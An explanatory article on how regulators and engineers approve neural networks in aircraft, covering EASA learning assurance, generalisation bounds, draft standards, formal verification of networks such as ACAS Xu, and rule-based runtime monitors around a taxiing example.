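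To move the trained network to the aircraft's computer, the developers then freeze the weights, remove parts that only training needs, convert the file to another format, and often store the weights with fewer digits so that the network runs faster. Any of these changes could alter the outputs. EASA therefore asks developers to set tolerances for the difference between the trained and deployed versions, and to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the deployed version.

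Suppose the taxiing network's distance estimates are allowed to differ by at most two centimetres between the two versions. The developers run the same test pictures through both and explain any larger difference. Agreement on the test pictures doesn't guarantee agreement on all others, and EASA expects developers to need further methods, such as formal proof. Hardware can also cause trouble because existing guidance does not fully cover graphics processors, which run networks quickly but have internal timing that is hard to predict.

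In the last step, reviewers confirm that the test data covered the domain, that every requirement has a test, and that someone has justified each discrepancy. The developers keep the data sets, the tools and the frozen network under version control so that an investigator can later work out which data produced each network. These records also help when the developers change the system. To approve the taxiing network for an airport with different lighting, they would revisit the domain, collect and label new data and repeat the tests, but they could keep the network's layout.

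### What a generalisation bound guarantees

One of EASA's objectives asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A network generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on the examples it learned from. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on the training data, E_in, and its expected error in operation, E_out. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that this gap is probably smaller than some tolerance ε:

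P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the training data. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, more than 99 in 100 training sets of the given size would produce a network whose error rate in operation is within five percentage points of its error rate in training.

The classical bounds go back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that the family can classify correctly however someone assigns yes-or-no labels to them. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can separate three points, as long as these are not in a row, for every possible labelling. No arrangement of four points allows this, so d is 3. For n training examples, EASA gives the bound as

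gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more flexible family. For straight lines, about 12,700 examples are enough to keep the gap below five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. A network with a million weights can easily have a VC dimension of a million or more, and at one million the same guarantee requires about 3.5 billion examples. The taxiing camera would need almost 100,000 hours to take that many pictures, and the pictures would not be independent.

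The classical bound is so loose because it must hold for any member of the family that training might select. A large network could merely memorise its training examples, in which case it would have no training error but a high error in operation. The bound has to allow for this case, even though training on real data usually produces a better network.

EASA accepts that bounds for large networks are often too wide to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It points to research that tightens them by compressing a network into a simpler one, and doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future. For now, developers can derive a bound from the test set. This bound applies to a single network that the developers fixed before the test, so it doesn't depend on the flexibility of the family. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 independent test pictures give the same five-point guarantee.

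This solution turns the objective into statistical testing. The bound rests on the same assumptions about independence and the operational profile, and demonstrating very low failure rates takes the same enormous samples. Learning assurance therefore does not remove the need for these samples, but it can provide evidence for the assumptions, for example that nobody trained the network on the test pictures and that those pictures match the domain.

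### Rules still in draft

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and for now the agency applies them project by project through special conditions. It began turning them into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how work is divided between people and machine, and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

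NPA 2025-07 sets out only a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt that framework to individual parts of aviation. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. EASA does not appear to have published it by early December.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the human user may be somewhere else or absent. Presumably, a taxiing system would be Level 2 if a pilot watches while it steers and Level 3 if the aircraft has no pilot. In early December, EASA still listed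 the issue as proposed.

The standards bodies' joint standard for learned components has taken longer than planned. ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to do for these components what DO-178C does for written software. It treats the network and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", and places a W-shaped process between the existing standards for systems and those for software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The first ballot on the draft had drawn about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A collection of worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

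The first release will cover only Levels C and D, and only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept learned components at those levels. The taxiing function in the example is Level B. Its network could use this route only if the surrounding design justified a lower level for it, and EASA does not lower the level merely because a network is a small part of a larger system.

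Other industries have arrived at similar processes. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages, which cover the scope of the assurance, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is its peer-reviewed version. The stages are close to those of the W, but they build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each claim. AMLAS provides patterns for the argument. A reviewer can then challenge a particular inference, such as the step from "the data cover every listed kind of weather" to "the network is safe in all weather", which would be harder to see in a list of completed objectives.

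For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard. It combines a lifecycle for data and training with a safety argument, and it works alongside two other standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. ISO 21448 suits learned components well, because a network that misreads a picture is usually working as its developers built it.

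### Whether a good process shows a good product

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. The agency wants to start with narrow, less critical uses, keep existing methods where they work, and learn from real applications before it sets standards. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution for that project and record it in an "issue paper".

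Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes how developers make the network over evaluating the network installed on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties it expects applicants to write requirements for and then demonstrate.

| Property | Definition | Question for the taxiing network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | How far are its distance estimates from the labels? |
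| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") | What does it report on a clear day, and what in snow? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | How large an error is likely on a new picture? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is | How far can an approver trust that error figure? |
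| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | How much does the estimate move if the picture gets a little darker? |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include every permitted sun angle and surface? |

Some of these definitions are ambiguous. "Level of confidence" could mean a confidence limit on the average error, which is the meaning used in the table's question, or a value that the network outputs with each estimate.

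The FAA's concern has some merit, because developers could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a network that steers by the runway edge lights. The FAA accepts process evidence for written software, but that process includes tracing the code itself. With a network, auditors can confirm that people checked the labels and kept the test set separate, but they can't confirm that the weights encode the right rule. Following a good process is therefore weaker evidence of a good product for a network than for written software.

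But measuring the six properties on pictures from the same airports might not expose this fault either. Steering by the lights would even count as intended behaviour under the FAA's definition, because the pictures lie inside the domain.

EASA does not seem to have answered the objection directly, but it has stated the principle behind its approach. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The FAA's own list partly supports this. Nobody can establish data completeness by examining the finished network. Estimating expected error also requires knowing how the model was developed. If a developer tried 40 versions on the test set and kept the best, its score probably overstates its performance, and only the development records can show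 that this happened.

EASA's process also measures the finished network more than the objection implies. Its objectives include performance, stability and robustness, first for the trained version and then for the deployed one, and these overlap with most of the FAA's properties. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also prefers applicants to focus on the frozen model and rely as little as possible on the training environment. Developers who want credit for the training itself must qualify the tools they used.

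In its slides for the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE standards committee argues instead that the standard limits risk by excluding Levels A and B and any learning in service, and by requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm. The committee also calls the approach performance-based, since safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. But it describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description fits poorly with an accepted level of error, because a network that meets its threshold will still give some wrong answers.

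The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests. Records can't make up for a network that performs badly in a sound test, but a test is sound only if someone can show where its data came from and how the developers used them. It is harder to say how much the other records add. An approver with a trustworthy test set would lose little by never seeing the training curves, which show how the error fell during training. But if the approver didn't know where the test pictures came from, the score would be almost impossible to interpret.

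### A cruise-level adviser and a traffic detector

Collins Aerospace, a US avionics maker, has gone through the FAA's route with a function that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose it because the risk was low. It only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and it is Level D, which means a failure would have minor effects.

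Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and operating domain, the origin of the training data, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance (a way to show that the network meets the rules) and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment approval. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was a small part of a larger piece of software.

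So even the FAA's first example combined process evidence with measurements of the product. It also avoided the hardest problems. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so developers can generate as much test data as they want. EASA similarly allows the test data for a network that imitates an accurate model to come entirely from that model. The inputs in the FAA's example are also likely to be a few numbers, such as weight and temperature, whose ranges engineers can state. A camera network has neither advantage, so the agreement is a limited precedent for the taxiing aircraft.

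Daedalean's traffic detector is a much closer match. A camera on the aircraft films the sky ahead, a neural network searches the footage for gliders, birds and other objects that may not be transmitting their position, and the system warns the pilot. The version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, began as a joint product with the US avionics maker Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA for Level C approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, with EASA reviewing the product at the same time.

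The detector follows the process that Daedalean had helped EASA develop. The company collects data by flying aircraft over different regions of Europe and the United States. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that Daedalean verifies the trained algorithm on a separate data set and then locks it. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, explains that the company tests and validates each software update before it is installed during ground maintenance. Gouverneur also told AOPA that the network always gives the same output for the same input. This lets an approver predict the output only for images that someone has already tested, although AOPA treats it as predictability.

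The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* gave 2023 as the launch date. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later reported that the company expected certification by early 2025, and in the summer of 2025 Gouverneur was aiming for the end of that year. By then the detector had passed two of four audits, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), and AOPA reported that the third would start that summer.

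In aviation software, these audits usually cover the plans, the development, the verification and the final results, in that order. If the detector's audits followed this pattern, the regulators had accepted how Daedalean planned and carried out the work, but had not finished reviewing the evidence that the network performs well enough. Both regulators were working out how to audit a learned component as they went, and Gouverneur said nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project, so the delay doesn't show that anything is wrong with the detector.

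Destinus, a Netherlands-based maker of uncrewed aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean, and has since completed the purchase. Aerospace Testing International reported that Daedalean would continue its civil work, while Destinus also plans to use the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles. As of early December 2026, nearly five years after the application, no one appears to have announced that either regulator has approved the detector.

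## Approval by mathematical proof

A frozen neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so someone who has the weights can calculate limits on its output over a whole region of inputs, including inputs that testing would miss. Supporters of proof want approval to rest on such limits. If a proof shows that the taxiing network's distance estimate is never wrong by more than half a metre for any picture in some region, the chance of a larger error in that region is zero, regardless of how often each picture occurs.

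Aviation already accepts mathematical proof as evidence for software written by programmers. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 made room for formal methods, which are techniques for proving properties of software and hardware mathematically. The standard emphasises soundness, meaning that a method never reports a property as proved when the property is false. Agogino and colleagues also list formal methods among the evidence for learned components.

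### A network small enough to prove by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose safety requires that the output y never exceed 2.5. A million random tests would find no violation but could not rule one out.

The simplest proof method uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit outputs at most 2. The same holds for the second unit, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in one unit and −1 in the other, and the method does not rule this out because it handles the units separately.

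A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and the limit drops from 4 to 3. Carrying such limits through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation. It is fast, but each line leaves a gap above the ReLU, and the gaps can add up over many layers.

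An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit is active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear formula.

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

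So y never exceeds 2, which proves the requirement. If the limit had been 1.5, the same search would have found a counterexample for the developers to examine, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

### Why exact proof is expensive

With n ReLU units there are 2ⁿ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of this method. ReLU units can encode logic puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, for example, "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is.

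Branch-and-bound tools avoid checking most cases by combining splitting with bound propagation. They split one unit, calculate limits for each half, and drop any half whose limits already meet the requirement. Suppose the tool splits the first unit in the example. If that unit is inactive, the limit on y is 2 whatever the second unit does, so this half needs no more work. If it is active, the line method still gives 3, and the tool has to split the second unit as well. The tool therefore examines three final cases instead of four. In a large network, a single early limit can remove an enormous number of cases.

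### Collision avoidance with 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an uncrewed aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. Its developers stored the advice for every situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which caused concern because certified avionics have little memory. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table. The version that Katz and colleagues studied had 45 networks, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. There was one network for each combination of previous advice and time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had 300 ReLU units and used five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) to score five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

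Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which also respond to all the inputs between the simulated ones. Their tool, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks a stated property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. During the search, the values before and after a ReLU may be inconsistent. Reluplex repairs these inconsistencies, and splits a unit into separate active and inactive cases only if it has needed five repairs. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the limits on the values determined which case applied to each of the others.

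The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
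| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| Four other properties, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 for each | Proved for all |

Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and did not finish five. Of the refutations, 35 concerned one property, and the requirement was at fault because the networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. The remaining refutation revealed a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown, and the team expected retraining to correct it.

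These proofs do not establish that the networks are safe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that formal methods have given strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used them to show full agreement with the original table. Werner describes a hybrid design, the Safety Net, meant to restore the information the networks lose. Katz and colleagues also left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions.

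### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. Each question consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property, and the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample before time runs out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make them as tight as possible. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. A deliberately simple tool that never splits a question into smaller cases settled 1,551.

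With a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including the five that Reluplex had not finished. In 2017, proving the first property in the table above took an average of 2.7 hours per network. The next table gives the winner's results on some of the other networks.

| Network | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing-life estimators | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
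| Taxiing controller with a model of its camera | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, a standard image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In April 2026 Levy and Perl wrote that formal proof was intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result shows that this is too pessimistic, at least for narrow questions. Each of the 18 questions was whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one picture could change the network's answer. Such changes presumably leave many units firmly active or inactive, so the tool has few to split. The vision transformers are far smaller but were harder to verify, partly because they contain functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The team that set the transformer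 questions had also removed the ones simple methods could answer, so the tools would have done better on an ordinary sample.

The traffic-sign result is more worrying for an approver. The three classifiers recognise between 82 and 96 per cent of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties. For 36 of them, the winning tool found a change of at most 15 brightness levels out of 255 that altered the classifier's answer.

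Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the network becomes less accurate. One such network classified 84 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer would stay the same for 66 per cent of the set if each pixel changed by up to 2 levels. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Figures this low would rule out most safety-critical uses.

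Results are better for networks that process measurements. In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published the report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. The project showed how proof can supply evidence for EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It recommended no particular tool and concluded that the tools needed to scale better.

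Collins supplied bearing-life networks to the competition in 2022, and they are still part of it. Some of the questions are about whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings are off by 5 to 40 per cent, others are about whether it moves in the right direction when readings rise or fall, and others are about whether it lies in an expected range for given conditions. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 questions, so scale no longer seems to be the main obstacle for networks of this kind and size.

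### Proof about the whole control loop

A limit on one output gives little information about where an aircraft will be a minute later, because each output changes the next input. Closed-loop proof therefore covers the network together with the physics of the system it controls.

Here is a simplified version of the taxiing problem, with illustrative numbers. Let e be the aircraft's distance from the centreline and ê the network's estimate, which is wrong by at most half a metre. Every second, the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimated distance:

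new e = e − ê/2

Since ê is e plus an error of at most 0.5, the new distance is at most half the old one plus 0.25 metres. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line is within 1.25 metres after one second and 0.875 metres after two. The same bound applies at every later step, so the aircraft stays within 2 metres and never reaches the 5-metre limit at which the monitor brakes. Engineers call the region within 2 metres of the line invariant. Since the aircraft never leaves this region, the proof has to establish the network's accuracy only inside it.

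Interval bounds would fail here. If e lies between −2 and 2, then ê lies between −2.5 and 2.5. A tool that treats them as unrelated calculates that the new distance could be as much as 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 metres. Repeating the step gives 5.125 metres, so after two seconds the tool cannot prove that the aircraft has stayed within the 5-metre limit, although the real aircraft is moving closer to the line. Tools for closed-loop proof therefore track which quantities vary together. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does this with zonotopes, shapes that record such dependencies and are easy to calculate with.

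The competition included some problems of this type. In one set, the tools had to prove or refute that a certificate for a controlled system marks out only safe states and that the system never leaves them, for every state within given bounds. Three tools settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six refutations, but the systems had at most six state variables. Another set concerned the stability of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The two best tools settled all 80 questions, and no other tool proved any. The α,β-CROWN team, which set these questions, had replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network that approximates them, which makes the problem easier. A proof about that network applies to a real quadrotor only if the approximation is good enough.

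### Nobody can define a centreline in pixels

The taxiing proof assumed that the estimate is right to within half a metre. Proving this for a camera network would require a formula for the position of the centreline in any picture, and anyone with that formula would have little need for the network. Proving that a network correctly detects aircraft would likewise require a formula for whether a picture contains one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, whereas a camera network receives pixels.

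Most of the competition's image questions avoid the need for a formula defining an aircraft by starting from a picture with a known label and asking whether small changes can alter the network's answer. This covers very little. One set allows for camera movement, which is closer to what an engineer cares about, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between pictures, which is 50,000 times as far.

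A more ambitious approach adds a model of the camera, as in the competition's taxiing controller. Its developers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the property can refer to the aircraft's true position. The property here was that the controller's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 questions. Developers could use such a result in a closed-loop proof, because the linear formula is much easier than the network to combine with the equations of motion.

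This is the most promising answer for the taxiing aircraft, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw. If that network never draws a seam of fresh tar, the proof does not cover that case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to demonstrate that a formal model is valid. For a learned model of a camera, they would presumably have to compare its pictures with real ones, so approval would still depend partly on statistical evidence.

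Zheng and colleagues suggest having the perception network output objects and their positions in an explicit form, together with its uncertainty and the conditions it relies on. Engineers could then concentrate formal proof on the parts whose requirements they can write down. For the taxiing aircraft, proof would establish that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline as long as the network's estimate is accurate to within half a metre. Testing would have to show how often the error exceeds half a metre, so the final claim would still be statistical, but testers would know exactly which errors to count.

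### Rounding and faulty tools

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give different outputs, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on an aircraft's computer.

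The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of this. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers also specified the software used to run the networks, which makes the results repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently on another system.

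Developers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly tighter error limit than the requirement sets. Suppose the error must be no more than 0.5 metres. If a proof limits it to 0.45 metres in exact arithmetic, and a separate analysis shows that rounding on the aircraft's computer shifts the estimate by at most 0.01 metres, then the error on the aircraft is at most 0.46 metres, which meets the requirement. If the deployed version stores its weights with fewer digits, the developers should run the proof on those weights.

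The proof tool also rounds its calculations. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues said this did not guarantee soundness. Some newer tools handle rounding better. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to account for it when running on an ordinary processor.

Programming errors are probably a bigger concern. The competition organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one wrong or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94. But they usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox reports some properties as proved when an intensive search has found no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. It reported 204 such results in the main track, and the organisers penalised only two of its answers. An approver therefore can't rely on competition results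 to establish whether a tool proves what it reports.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track without a penalty. An approver who normally asks how engineers developed and checked a tool would have little to examine. It would be better for the tool to output its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check, because then only the checking program would need to be trustworthy. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually but did not in 2026.

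### Inputs outside the proved region

A proof applies only to inputs within the region it specifies. For a network with a few numerical inputs, developers can often divide the whole operating domain into regions and prove something about the network's behavior in each. The certificate questions in the competition already covered every state within stated bounds.

For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a proof that allows each pixel to change by at most one brightness level up or down covers up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10⁴⁷⁷¹. This is far more than anyone could test, but it is only about one in 10¹⁹³¹¹ of all possible pictures of that size. Nearly all the others are noise that no camera would produce. To exclude the noise but keep every possible picture of a runway, developers would need a definition of what counts as a picture of a runway, which nobody can write.

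The limits of the region also matter in service. If a proof covers distances between 500 and 5,000 metres and speeds below 200 metres per second, a short program can check whether the current input is covered and switch to a fallback if it is not. It is harder for a camera system to check whether its camera model could have produced a given picture. The system can still use other sensors to check simpler things, such as the aircraft's position and speed. Engineers can prove properties of the checking program much more easily than properties of the network.

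## Containing the learned part with a rule-based monitor

Under runtime assurance, approval depends on the monitor and the fallback. Engineers verify both thoroughly, but the network can remain unverified. If the fallback can always recover the aircraft in time, an approver doesn't need to know why the network makes mistakes, and needs only a rough idea of how often it does.

### The Simplex architecture

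The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper that Sha co-wrote. The design pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that performs better. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, writes that the combined system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

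*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs for sorting a list. Engineers have proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. They run the fast program first and prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any item. A verified check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore always correct, and a fault in the fast program can only cause delay.

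This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command takes effect. If it could, the system carries out the command, whether or not it is the right one.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and tuned for performance. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Both controllers are conventional software, so the 777 is a precedent for the architecture but not for learned components.

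### When the monitor has to act

A system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits, allowing for the time it takes to detect a problem and respond.

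The switching rule follows from this definition. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays within its limits, because every accepted command leads to another state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so it would hold even if the network produced random numbers.

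For the taxiing aircraft, let e be the distance from the centreline, u the speed at which the aircraft drifts away from it, and τ the time needed to detect the drift and react. If the aircraft drifts a further distance r during recovery and must stay within L of the line, its state is recoverable when

e + uτ + r ≤ L

Suppose the limit is 5 metres from the line, the aircraft drifts at 1 metre per second, detection and reaction take 1 second, and the aircraft drifts another 1.5 metres during recovery. The monitor must act by the time the aircraft is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 metres from the line. If the monitor waited until 5 metres, as in the simple braking requirement used earlier, the aircraft would end up 7.5 metres away.

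Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in 3 seconds. The drift also falls steadily to zero, which adds 1.5u metres, and the rule becomes e ≤ 5 − 2.5u. A fixed threshold of 2.5 metres is therefore safe only if the drift never exceeds 1 metre per second. The last row of the table shows an aircraft at half the speed, with the same heading and braking force as the second row.

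| Forward speed (m/s) | Drift (m/s) | Drift before braking (m) | Drift while braking (m) | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 m |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 m |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 m |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 m |

At a drift of 2 metres per second, the monitor would have to act while the aircraft was still on the centreline. Halving the forward speed lets the aircraft get much further from the centreline before the monitor has to act, because it halves both the drift speed and the braking time.

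Many systems are too complicated for a formula like this, but their monitors can repeatedly simulate the fallback during operation and switch to it just before the simulated recovery would fail. The US Air Force's F-16s carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and it carries out that manoeuvre when the path comes too close to the terrain on its map. Here the unverified component is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 the system recovered the jet of a student who had passed out in a turn. Simulation is less reliable the further ahead the monitor has to predict, because small errors in the model or the sensor readings matter more.

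### What still needs verification

The standards body ASTM turned the architecture into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was also written for unmanned aircraft but may apply to parts of crewed ones. It allows any "complex function", including a neural network, that was not developed by accepted aviation methods, as long as four verified parts surround it.

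| Part | Job on the taxiing aircraft | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks sensor readings before the other parts use them | It catches readings that are out of range or inconsistent with one another |
| Monitor | Decides whether the aircraft can still recover | It detects trouble early enough throughout the permitted conditions |
| Switch | Passes on commands from either the network or the fallback | Exactly one source is in control at any time, and changing over causes no harmful jolt |
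| Fallback | Brakes the aircraft to a stop | It is ready whenever the monitor selects it and keeps the aircraft within 5 metres of the line |

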